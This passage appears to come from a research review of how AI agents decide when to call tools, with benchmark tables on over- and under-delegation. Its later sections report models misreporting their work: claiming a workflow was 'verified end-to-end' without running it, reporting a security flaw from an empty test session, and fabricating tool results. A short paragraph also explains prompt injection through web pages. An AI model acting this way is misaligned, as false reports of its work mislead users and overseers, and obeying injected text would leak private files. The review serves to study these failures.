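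### Does delegation stop a model from improving?

The theory's most distinctive claim is that an agent won't get better through experience at tasks it could do alone if it keeps delegating them. Wang and colleagues compare two students who get full marks on an exam, one from memory and the other by looking everything up. A semester later, the first student is faster and can apply the material to new problems, while the second is helpless without a phone.

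Unlike students sitting an exam, most deployed models don't learn from answering questions, because their weights are fixed. Ten thousand multiplications leave such a model's weights unchanged, whether it uses a calculator or works them out itself. The claim is true of it only in the trivial sense that it won't improve either way. An agent that keeps notes can improve without new weights, and looking things up is a good way to get useful notes, but the theory excludes this kind of improvement by holding memory and tools fixed. A developer might later train a new model on records of the old one's work, but the effect would depend on what those records contain, and a correct search result could be better training material than a wrong guess.

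So the claim has to be about training, and Wang and colleagues describe a mechanism. A model rewarded only for its final answers learns to rely on a dependable tool. Its unaided reasoning then stops affecting the reward, so training no longer improves that reasoning.

Models rewarded only for the final answer can call tools when they don't need them. Kumar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Search-R1, a method that uses this kind of reward. On questions the original model had answered correctly without tools in all five attempts, the trained model still called the search engine 84.1% of the time. A model they trained with their own method, which gives separate credit to each part of a run, did so 33.5% of the time.

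The second half doesn't follow as easily, because a model that calls a tool still writes reasoning before and after the call, and the reward strengthens that reasoning too. Ma and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on about 15,000 questions about images, rewarding only right answers. They trained each model once with the crop-and-zoom tool and once without it, then tested all four versions without the tool.

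| Model | Unaided accuracy before training | After training with the tool | After training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |

The versions trained with the tool differed from those trained without it by less than one percentage point, and some did better while others did worse. They should have done clearly worse if access to a tool held back a model's own ability. The models' unaided ability improved far more than their use of the tool, and accounted for at least 70% of the total change that Ma and colleagues measured over training.

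*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found the same improvement in a model that zoomed frequently, on questions it could often have answered without zooming. This is a stronger test than a model that rarely called the tool. During training, the model's accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V\*, a benchmark that tests the perception of small visual details, and from 69.3% to 73.5% on another benchmark, HR-Bench 4K. Early access to tools may even help a little. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that could never use tools finished at 58.1%, 1.1 points below an otherwise identical agent that used them early in training and later mostly stopped.

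Wang and colleagues still have a point about rewards. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) examined questions where the model's encoding of the image already contained the detail that a tool would enlarge. It measured the share of these questions that a tool-trained model could solve without the tool but a model trained without tools could not. The share peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14%, which the paper explains by saying that nothing in the training objective required the model to retain what it had absorbed. Its remedy is to train the model to produce the tool's observations itself.

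Training a model only to reason without tools can lead it to use them poorly when they are available. *SpatialCLI* (2026) compared several ways of teaching a model to reason about space. When tools were available, the version trained only for unaided reasoning used them on 40.3% of test items, but made about 51 calls on each of those items, mostly repetitive. The version trained both with and without tools used them on 81.5% of items and averaged 1.27 calls per item across the whole test.

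All this evidence comes from small models, and nearly all of it from tools for looking at images. A model using such a tool must still interpret the enlarged picture, so it keeps practising that skill, whereas a calculator does the whole multiplication. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws a similar distinction for people, who keep what they learn from a map when the map is gone, whereas researchers have linked satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. A model trained with a calculator always at hand might well end up worse at arithmetic than one trained without. Kumar and colleagues found no such loss in models trained with their own method. Without tools, those models scored within 0.3 points of the originals on school mathematics. But they had learned to call tools selectively, so the result doesn't show what habitual calling would do.

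If practice does turn out to matter, the cost-benefit rule has room for it. Let g be the future benefit of attempting a task alone, on the same scale as the other terms. A call is then worth making only if

P(tool) − P(alone) > scaled extra cost + g.

If a deployed model's weights are fixed and its records aren't used in later training, g is zero. During training, g might be substantial for arithmetic but close to zero for an obscure date, because a model can't learn a date by trying to remember it.

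### Planners, reward maximisers and workflows

Wang and colleagues contrast their view with three others. One treats an agent as a planner that uses an internal model of the world to work out the best sequence of steps. They object that this view assumes the agent already has enough information and gives it no criterion for when to look something up. The objection is fair for planners that assume complete information, but planners that represent their own uncertainty can use Howard's value of information as that criterion.

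In reinforcement learning, a call is an action like any other, and the agent should make it if it leads to more reward. Wang and colleagues point out that such an agent can overuse tools as long as it keeps getting rewarded. That is true when only correct answers are rewarded, but a designer can also penalise calls. They recommend this themselves, citing OTC-PO, a training method that penalises unnecessary calls. Their disagreement with the reinforcement learning approach is therefore mostly about what to reward.

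Engineers who build workflows care most that a process finishes correctly every time. Wang and colleagues complain that this priority tolerates needless calls and does little to improve the model's own ability. A bank might happily accept both drawbacks. It would want an agent to check the balance before every payment, even if the figure was already in the context from a minute earlier, because the check costs almost nothing and leaves a record for auditors.

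Wang and colleagues say that their position suits cases where the main bottleneck is using knowledge efficiently and developing ability, rather than optimal control or speed. This applies to a developer training a model to run offline on a phone, but not to most people who use a deployed agent, because they want a right answer soon and gain nothing from the model's practice.

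## Delegating too much: how often it happens and what it damages

Wang and colleagues worry about what needless calls do to a model's own ability. A more immediate harm, and one that is easier to measure, is that a model sometimes calls a tool for a question it can answer by itself and then gets the answer wrong. Even when the answer is still right, the call wastes time and money.

### How often models call tools they don't need

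*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) provides an early measure of tool overuse. A model answers a set of questions without tools, then answers them again with tools available. Its overuse rate is the share of all the questions that it got right alone but still called a tool for. If a model can solve 80% of the questions alone and calls a tool on half of those, its rate is 40%. If a model becomes more capable but calls tools just as often, its rate rises, because it needs help with fewer questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was above 50%. Qian and colleagues also gave two agents built on GPT models 50 problems that needed no tools, with instructions to use tools only when necessary. One agent, XAgent, still made 44 tool calls, 35 of them to its file system. The agents took about ten times as long as GPT did by itself.

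Sun and colleagues designed When2Tool to test the decision on more kinds of task. It has 18 environments, each with its own simulated tools, such as a calculator, a document search or a meeting scheduler. Fifteen environments pose single questions, and the other three chain three questions so that each answer is needed for the next question. A program checks the answers exactly.

The 2,250 single-question test tasks include 750 easy ones, such as adding 20 and 20. With a prompt that neither encouraged nor discouraged tools, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on the easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Using a tool on every easy task should take only about 800 calls, counting two for each document search (one to find the document and one to read it). Llama made nearly twice that many.

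Some of these calls were sensible. Qwen3-1.7B can solve only 37% of the easy tasks unaided, and when a prompt forbade tools, accuracy on easy tasks fell by an average of 18.1 points across the six models. Llama-3.3-70B's calls are harder to justify, since it can solve about three-quarters of the easy tasks unaided.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, also calls tools it doesn't need. In *To Call or Not to Call*, it got 99% of 1,000 multiplication problems right unaided, so a calculator could correct only about 1% of its answers. Given the choice, it used the calculator on 66% of the problems. It also searched the web on 49% of 314 short factual questions, although searching corrected a wrong answer on only 11%. The calculator was free and ran locally, so those calls wasted little, but the searches cost money.

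An agent can also be right to search but then search too many times. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared the number of searches models made with the number they needed, on questions they handled correctly. The models averaged 0.620 searches per question but needed only 0.364, a surplus of about 70%.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B called a tool it didn't need in 38.2% of arithmetic cases. But whether a model mostly called tools too often or too rarely depended on both the model and the subject, so a general instruction to call tools less would help in some cases and do harm in others.

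Models sometimes call a tool that can't help at all. Zeng and colleagues tested this with part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, in which every available tool is irrelevant to the question. A model passes if it replies in ordinary text, which can include explaining that the tools don't fit. The strongest models failed by calling an irrelevant tool on 19.8% of questions, and open models did so on 37.5%.

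### Accuracy with and without a Python interpreter

In their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues measured how access to a tool changes a model's answers. They first ran 16 models without tools on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, with eight runs per problem for each model. A problem counted as easy for a model if the model got it right in at least half of those runs, and as hard otherwise. They then gave the models a Python interpreter, let them decide when to use it, and ran every problem eight more times.

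The table gives the results for seven of the models. The last column combines the results for the easy and hard problems, weighted by the number of each.

| Model | Calls per problem (easy / hard) | Easy problems: alone → with tool | Hard problems: alone → with tool | All problems: alone → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 11.2% → 17.0% | 95.3% → 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 / 0.88 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 11.9% → 62.9% | 85.2% → 83.0% |
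| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 23.4% → 68.5% | 36.4% → 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 / 1.26 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 9.0% → 20.1% | 96.3% → 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 / 0.92 | 99.2% → 97.6% | 8.1% → 10.3% | 96.1% → 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 / 0.58 | 88.6% → 39.4% | 23.2% → 8.9% | 77.3% → 34.2% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 / 1.83 | 89.9% → 96.9% | 19.3% → 52.7% | 82.0% → 92.0% |

Difficulty had surprisingly little effect on how often the models called tools. Gemini 3 Pro made almost the same number of calls on easy and hard problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.2-3B made fewer on the hard ones. With tools, most models lost accuracy on easy problems and gained it on hard ones. SimpleTIR-7B, which gained on both, was trained with a method that filters out runs with useless tool turns.

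Sorting the problems into easy and hard exaggerates this pattern through regression to the mean. The paper describes only one set of eight unaided runs, which supplied both the easy/hard split and the "alone" scores. Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance on every problem in some group, and the tool makes no difference. By luck, the model will solve some of these problems in six or seven of the eight runs and others in only one or two. The problems sorted as easy will average about 61%, and those sorted as hard about 31%. When the model runs them all again with the tool, the easy and hard problems will both average about 50%, so the useless tool will seem to have lowered scores by 11 points on easy problems and raised them by 19 on hard ones.

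Combining the piles removes the distortion because the lucky and unlucky scores cancel out. Five of the seven models still do worse with the tool. For GPT-5.2, luck can explain very little of the loss on easy problems, because only 59 problems were in its hard pile. Gemini 3 Pro had 196 hard problems and gained 51 points on them, so luck could explain much of its 11-point loss on easy ones.

Zeng and colleagues also sorted these problems, and some from the school mathematics competition AIME, by success rate over 1,024 unaided runs. That many runs measure each rate to within about three percentage points, and the scores with the tool came from separate runs. Access to the tool still lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems that it solved more than about 80% of the time alone, so some of the loss is real. Tool calls also didn't become consistently rarer as the unaided success rate rose.

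Some of the scores are hard to believe. Claude Haiku 4.5 should solve far more than 36% of grade-school problems, so the low figure may come from how the experiment parsed its answers. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on easy AIME problems when it had the interpreter, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than the effect of 1.33 calls per problem. The direction of the effect on easy problems is therefore more reliable than its size.

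On GSM8K, GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per easy problem, so at most one run in ten contained a call. Calls could explain the whole 4.3-point loss only if they turned a right answer into a wrong one in more than 40% of those runs. Much of the loss probably came from runs with no call, as it did for the image model that Ma and colleagues tested.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) show in *When Tools Get in the Way* that giving models an unnecessary tool can make them fail questions they can answer from memory. They wrote 500 such questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, and tested models with and without a tool that covered the same subject but couldn't answer the question. Six models got 98.2% right without the tool and 63.5% with it available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. It correctly identified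 an anemometer without a tool, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information, as if the tool's description limited what it was allowed to discuss.

The effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-OSS-20B lost about one point, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. Llama-3.3-70B fell to 38.0%, but it called the tool on 76.0% of the questions, so the calls themselves probably caused more of its drop. A comparison of scores with and without tools measures more than the effect of the calls, because a model can also lose points by declining to answer. Declining isn't over-delegation, since the model hasn't delegated anything.

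### When searching makes a good answer worse

The effect of a call is easier to see when the model has to make one on every item. *To Call or Not to Call* made GPT-OSS-120B search the web for each of the 500 descriptions of people, places and other entities. It sorted the answers by factual accuracy into a low band (up to 0.1), a middle band, and a high band (0.9 and above), then counted how many changed band.

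| Accuracy without search | Items | Moved up | Stayed in the same band | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle (needs help) | 350 | 154 (44%) | 188 (54%) | 8 (2%) |
| High (already good) | 150 | None possible | 102 (68%) | 48 (32%) |
| All | 500 | 154 (31%) | 290 (58%) | 56 (11%) |

Search raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.76, but it made about a third of the good answers worse and left 58% of all answers in the same band. Of the 56 answers that got worse, 48 were already good before the search, so an agent that could recognize good answers and skip the search for them would avoid most of the damage.

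Regression to the mean affects this table too, because an answer in the top band can only stay there or fall. Running the model at temperature 0 limits this, but an answer written after a search makes different claims, and the other language model that marks them can make mistakes. Some of the 48 would probably have dropped even if the search results had been harmless.

Searching doesn't always help on average, either. On 500 factual questions drawn from real conversations with ChatGPT, forced searching lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.53 to 0.45. GPT-5.5's score rose slightly on the same questions, from 0.85 to 0.87, but fell from 0.65 to 0.57 on the set of 314 short factual questions.

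### How a needless call leads to a wrong answer

Making a call gives the model new ways to fail. A calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so if a model does worse with one, the model must have entered the wrong expression, failed to produce a valid call or misused the result. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, scored 0.52 on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with very large numbers, when it worked alone and 0.28 when it had to use a calculator. On plain multiplication, the calculator raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 0.42 to a perfect score and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.17 to zero.

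A well-formed request can still return unhelpful results. For one of the 500 items, GPT-OSS-120B had to write a paragraph about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour's place on the spectrum and its associations with calm and openness, and every claim passed the fact check. The search results were all about football, covering Coventry City, an English club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and Sky Blue FC, a women's team in New Jersey. With these in its context, the model wrote that "Sky Blue" refers primarily to Coventry City, didn't mention the colour as a meaning of its own, and scored 0.58.

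The original answer had no errors, but the new one has at least two. It gives the year Coventry joined the Football League as 1898 instead of 1919, and it swaps the stadium's old and new names. The search moved the answer away from a subject on which the model was more reliable, and the model then got details wrong. The fall from 1 to 0.58 slightly overstates the harm, because it is easier to be right about a colour's soothing associations than about dates. The user also may not have meant the colour.

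In that example, the results were mostly true but irrelevant. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what happens when a tool returns something false. They had a language model rewrite real search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. They also planted false claims in a subagent's summaries and changed the numbers that a code interpreter returned. They then counted how often each model switched to the false answer on questions it had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts.

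Across 14 models, those that read altered results gave up 56.4% of their correct answers with search, 33.5% with the code interpreter and 26.8% with the subagent. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. Stronger models still did this, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 giving up between 33.3% and 40.0% of their correct answers in the search test.

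Every result in these tests was false, which is far from normal. If one search in twenty returned something misleading and the model adopted it 40% of the time, a needless search would replace a right answer with a wrong one about once in fifty tries. That risk is small, but a needless search has no benefit to offset it.

One explanation is that models trust a statement more because it comes from a tool. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* traces this to the harness, which adds another model's guess to the context under the same label as a sensor reading or a database record. The paper argues that better models therefore can't fix the problem.

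Yang and colleagues tested whether the source label matters by presenting the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user and as background text. Models adopted false subagent summaries at similar rates in all three forms. They were no more likely to adopt false search results labelled as tool output than those attributed to the user, and background text was the most persuasive. The label made a large difference only for code, where models were much more likely to accept a wrong number if it seemed to come from the interpreter. That bias is reasonable, because interpreters rarely get arithmetic wrong. For search and subagents, the models' main weakness seems to be accepting whatever is in their context, whatever its source.

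The written reasoning of some models included the correct value and doubts about the result, but their answers gave the user the false value without a warning.

Tool calls may also do harm by lengthening the context. Zeng and colleagues blame this for the losses on easy problems, arguing that calls add text without useful information, but they didn't test it separately from the other causes. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the prompt's format, the calling procedure and the tool's output. When the questions contained distracting material, models often lost more accuracy by following the calling procedure than they gained from running the tool. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on answerable questions rose as the search limit increased to about seven, then declined as the limit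 increased to 19. The decline alone doesn't show whether the extra searches hurt accuracy by lengthening the context or by bringing in bad pages.

### Money, time and exposure

Over-delegation costs money even when it doesn't harm the answer, and the tool's fee can be the smaller part of the cost. When GPT-5.5 chose whether to search on the 500 descriptions, search fees appear to have been $0.94 of the $5.80 total.

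Much of the rest comes from running the model again after each call. Suppose a conversation starts at 4,000 tokens and each search adds 2,000. An agent that answers at once reads 4,000 tokens. An agent that searches three times before answering reads 4,000, then 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000, for a total of 28,000, or seven times as much. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but they still charge for it. o4-mini used 722 tokens per correct response with no searches and more than 9,000 with a limit of 19 searches.

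Tools can also save tokens. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that a Python tool could reduce token use on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and Omni-MATH, although it improved accuracy little. Tools increased token use most on HotpotQA, where they improved the answers only modestly. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that tools raised token use by up to about 35% for 4-billion-parameter models that needed several calls, while 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with tools.

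A tool call saves no work if the model has already solved the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking using Python to confirm conclusions it had already reached in its reasoning. Such a check is worth making when the reasoning might be wrong, but on an easy problem the user pays for both the reasoning and the code and gets the same answer from each.

The delay depends on the tool. In the tests of 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models, running the code took less than a second, and most of the delay came from the model writing. A web search or a subagent can take much longer, and a call that needs another call's result has to wait for it to finish.

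Calls also send information out. A search query might contain a patient's name or details of an unannounced merger, and it goes to another company, which may keep it in a log. If the model answers from memory, only the company that runs the model receives the conversation. A subagent run by the same company adds less exposure, unless it has tools of its own.

Needless searches also bring in text, some of which may be hostile. A web page can contain instructions written for AI agents, such as to forward the user's files to a certain address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model can't always distinguish text it should only read from instructions it should follow. An agent that makes 1,000 needless searches a day, with five results each, takes in 5,000 extra pieces of text from strangers. The danger is greatest for an agent that can also read private files and send messages,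 because one successful instruction could make it leak the files.

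## Delegating too little: guesses, unchecked work and endless deliberation

An agent that never searches avoids search fees and hostile web pages, but it has to answer everything from its training data, which may be out of date or lack the answer.

### What under-delegation looks like

The most familiar form of delegating too little is guessing a fact the model doesn't know. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and today's weather there. The model can safely name the capital from memory, but it has to call a weather service or it will make up the weather.

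Facts that have changed are harder to catch, because the model learned them and may have no sign that they are out of date. *To Call or Not to Call* includes a set of short factual questions, one of which asks who the richest billionaire in China is. A model trained a year or two ago may give a name that was right at the time. Test answers also go out of date, so a grader can mark a model wrong for finding the new name. That may partly explain why GPT-5.5 scored lower on this set when it had to search.

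Models also attempt long calculations unaided. The same paper tested seven models on squaring numbers with an average of 22 digits. Mistral Small 3.1 got none right alone and 66% right when it had to use a calculator. Given the choice, it used the calculator on 56% of the problems and scored 35%. Getting 66% of those problems right and none of the others would give a score of 37%, so skipped calls account for nearly all of the drop from 66%. The other six models, including GPT-5.5, used the calculator on at least 97% of the problems, though GPT-5.5 could do 81% of them without it.

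An agent can also report a check it never carried out. In June 2026 Anthropic described a session in which Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest model, edited a workflow for reporting revenue. The model ran several checks without running the workflow, then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran it and got an error.

Finally, an agent can reason at length about its surroundings instead of looking at them. For example, a coding agent might write several paragraphs about what a function probably returns, and still be wrong, when it could have opened the file in one call.

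### Four policies on 500 questions

*To Call or Not to Call* compared four policies on its 500 descriptions of people, places and other entities. The percentages in the table are the share of questions on which the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
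| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral is the plain case. It never searched, and it lost 13 points compared with searching every time. (A prompt can cause the same error in other models, as when Sun and colleagues forbade tools and accuracy fell even on easy tasks.)

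GPT-OSS-120B is harder to judge. It scored four points less than when it had to search every time, but it chose its searches well. With about 150 searches, it gained 11 of the 15 points it would have gained by always searching. The other 350 searches would have added four points to its average, or 20 fully correct answers, which is about 0.06 of an answer per search. If a search has a scaled cost above 0.06, GPT-OSS-120B did better by choosing when to search than it would have by always searching. It could still have done better by choosing more of the right questions to search for.

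GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions, close to the 39% that would have been best in hindsight, but its score did not improve. Searching on a random 32% would have gained about a third of a point, so its selection was no better than chance on this measure. Some of the nine-point gap to the hindsight score is probably luck, but the rest comes from searching on the wrong questions, so GPT-5.5 both over-delegated and under-delegated on the same test. A model can make both errors often even when its overall call rate looks about right.

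### Saying a tool is needed and using it

A model may skip a tool call because it misjudges the task, or despite judging the task correctly. Li and colleagues built a benchmark to separate these cases. It has 310 tasks that require tools, 398 that require none (such as translating or summarizing) and 368 that mix the two, like the question about France. They tested 18 models in two ways. In one, the model could only list the tools it would need. In the other, it worked on the task normally while they recorded which tools it used.

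They scored each list X against the correct set of tools T by the overlap between them:

J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

For the question about France, T contains only the weather service. An agent that calls the weather service scores 1, one that also looks up the capital scores 1/2, and one that calls nothing scores 0. If a task requires no tools, the agent scores 1 for calling none and 0 for calling any.

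The table gives average scores out of 100, first for the tools the model listed and then for the tools it used.

| Model | Tools required (listed / used) | Mixed (listed / used) | No tools required (listed / used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 / 84 | 54 / 37 | 24 / 46 |
| GPT-5 | 97 / 81 | 86 / 37 | 94 / 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 / 94 | 86 / 50 | 68 / 33 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 99 / 57 | 53 / 44 | 8 / 45 |
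| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98 / 97 | 54 / 45 | 25 / 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99 / 56 | 67 / 36 | 41 / 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 99 / 97 | 58 / 53 | 33 / 17 |

On tasks that require tools, every model listed them almost perfectly, but some then failed to use them. Li and colleagues conclude that these models know a tool is needed but don't act on it, which is too generous for several models. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B, for example, also listed tools for 92% of the tasks that required none, so its near-perfect score may only mean that it lists tools for almost every task.

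GPT-5 is better evidence for their conclusion, because it could tell the two kinds of task apart when asked but still scored only 81 for its tool use when tools were required. This ability may be somewhat exaggerated, though, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to produce the reference solutions and discarded tasks on which those solutions didn't fit the intended pattern.

GPT-5.5 used required tools more reliably than GPT-5, but it called a tool on about two-thirds of the tasks that needed none. Some of its improvement may come from calling tools more often in general. The benchmark also gives each task the same label for every model, although a small model may not be able to do alone what a large model can.

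### Thinking instead of looking

In early 2025, people worried that models trained to reason at length would reason too much and act too little. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) examined 4,018 runs of agents working on software issues and scored each run for overthinking. Agents with higher scores resolved fewer issues, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as non-reasoning models. As scores rose, success fell more steeply for the non-reasoning models.

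A hard issue could cause both long deliberation and failure, so the correlation doesn't prove that deliberation causes failure. The paper's practical test is more persuasive. An agent with a low reasoning setting attempted each issue twice, and the attempt with the lower overthinking score was kept. This resolved 27.3% of the issues, nearly as many as a high reasoning setting, and cost $800 instead of roughly $1,400. Comparing two attempts at the same issue controls for difficulty, but an agent may still deliberate longer because it is already stuck.

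Later results suggest that reasoning itself wasn't the problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 97 for using required tools, compared with 57 for the instruct version. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 56, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro, from 2026, scored 97. *The Danger of Overthinking* had proposed built-in support for tool calls and selective reinforcement learning as remedies, and developers have since trained many reasoning models to use tools. But the tasks in Li and colleagues' tests need at most three tools, and a model that calls a weather service promptly may still deliberate too long over a large codebase.

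Coding agents also act on guesses about their environment when they could use tools to check it. *StateMirror* (2026) attributes hallucinated tool calls, such as trying to edit a file that doesn't exist, to agents not grounding their calls in the actual environment. It found such calls in 43.9% of 4,398 runs. The rate was 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for successful ones. Among runs with at least one hallucinated call, failed runs averaged 5.3 and successful ones 3.1.

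Some of those guesses may have been sensible. If an agent tries a likely file name and gets an error, it has learned something and used only one call, the same number it would have needed to list the directory. Guessing does more harm when the call succeeds on the wrong file, or when the agent never makes a call that could expose the mistake.

### Invented checks and results

Anthropic's revenue workflow example comes from a review of 886 sessions in which its staff used a near-final version of Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the review and reports that fewer than 10% of the sessions had a clear problem. The most common problem was stating an unverified guess as fact, which happened 41 times. In 16 instances the model claimed that work was done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 it invented details it had never observed. Anthropic used Claude to screen the sessions, so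 the review may have missed some problems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the workflow among its examples of how Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers. Another example is a security finding based on a test the model didn't run. While investigating a feature that stores credentials, the model opened a test session, did nothing in it, and reported that one customer's requests could be authenticated with another's credentials. When the user objected, the model confirmed that the session contained no events. It could easily have checked in both cases, because it had a tool for running the workflow and had already opened the session for the security test.

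When a weaker model makes up a tool's result, the harness can be partly responsible. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older or smaller models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs in which a model reported a tool's result when no tool had run ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. In nearly all the cases Gurram could trace, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness took the answer without running the call. The model had decided to delegate but filled in the result itself, which a harness that stopped the reply after the call would have prevented. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native call format.

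A model may also invent results when it lacks the tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes earlier models writing out fake calls and results as if a database had replied. Mythos Preview avoided this 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model, and typically explained that it didn't have the tool.

An agent can invent a result even after it has called a tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up values such as an account balance, with every lookup set to fail. When the tool returned an error, the model always reported the failure. When the tool reported success but returned something unusable, the model often presented a bad value as the answer, made one up, or gave a false reason for not answering. It did so in 45.3% of cases when the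 value was redacted and 18.6% when it was out of date or unavailable. Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

Calling again wouldn't have helped in those tests, so the mistake was not reporting that the lookup had failed. Sethi and colleagues cut the rate of this mistake from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering.

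### Is the evidence ready for the decision?

A confidence threshold can't prevent an agent from falsely reporting that it ran a test. Suppose Mythos 5 was 97% sure that the revenue workflow would run. That might have justified telling the user that the workflow would probably work, but claiming to have run it would still have been false, however confident the model was.

In their paper on epistemic action, Liu and colleagues suggest that before an agent answers or acts, it should ask whether its evidence is ready for the decision. In the workflow case, the agent had to decide whether to report that the change worked from start to finish, but it had only offline checks and no real run. Asking this question, rather than whether it knows the answer, focuses the agent on what it has observed instead of how sure it feels.

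An agent can choose between ways of improving its evidence by estimating Howard's value of information for each step and subtracting the step's cost. But it can only choose from the steps available to it. If its only tools are for search, it can't run an experiment, however accurately it estimates the value of one. An agent may therefore delegate too little because its designers left out the tool it needed.

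Liu and colleagues propose telling the causes apart by giving an agent the same task in two versions. In the first, the agent is explicitly given the step it needs. In the second, the step is available, but the agent isn't told when to use it. An agent that succeeds only in the first version is failing to recognize that its evidence is inadequate. They haven't run this test, and they leave open how an agent should estimate the value of better evidence, which is the hard part of applying the rule.

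### Why a missing call is hard to find

A tool call that the agent should have made but didn't is harder to find than a needless one, because it leaves no entry in the log. An operator can test whether a logged call was needed by running the task again without the tool and seeing whether the answer is just as good. Finding a missing call means checking the agent's answers, including the fluent ones that look fine.

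Ordinary scoring can fail to detect that an agent rarely uses its tools. In Gurram's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of runs, yet it scored 63.4% under a rule that looked for words from a reference text in the answer. Many answers passed because they mentioned the right city or event. The model scored 5.6% on the same runs when a program checked which tools had run and whether their results supported the answer. Human graders made similar mistakes. In eight of 18 cases where they disagreed with the program, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

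Under-delegation can look like a strength. Gurram corrupted one input in each agent's first tool call to see whether the agent would recover. An earlier analysis had reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 95% of these errors, but the model had mostly made no tool calls, so there was nothing to corrupt.

When an agent claims a specific action, an operator can check the claim against the log. In the security case, a log of the test session would have shown no events. The workflow case is harder to catch, because the log contained several real checks and a reader had to notice that one was missing. A date stated from memory is harder still, since the agent makes no claim about where it came from. One of Gurram's automatic rules flagged answers containing a number that appeared in no tool result. Only 24% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall, partly because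 the rule also picked up list numbering and parts of dates.

Liu and colleagues argue that a list of tool calls is an inadequate record because it doesn't show what each call was for. They want the agent to log the decision it faces, the evidence it has before and after each step, and what it expected the step to change. An entry for the revenue workflow would then have shown a decision to report success with no run to support it. But the agent writes this log itself, so the log could contain the same invented checks as the report.

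### When answering alone is right

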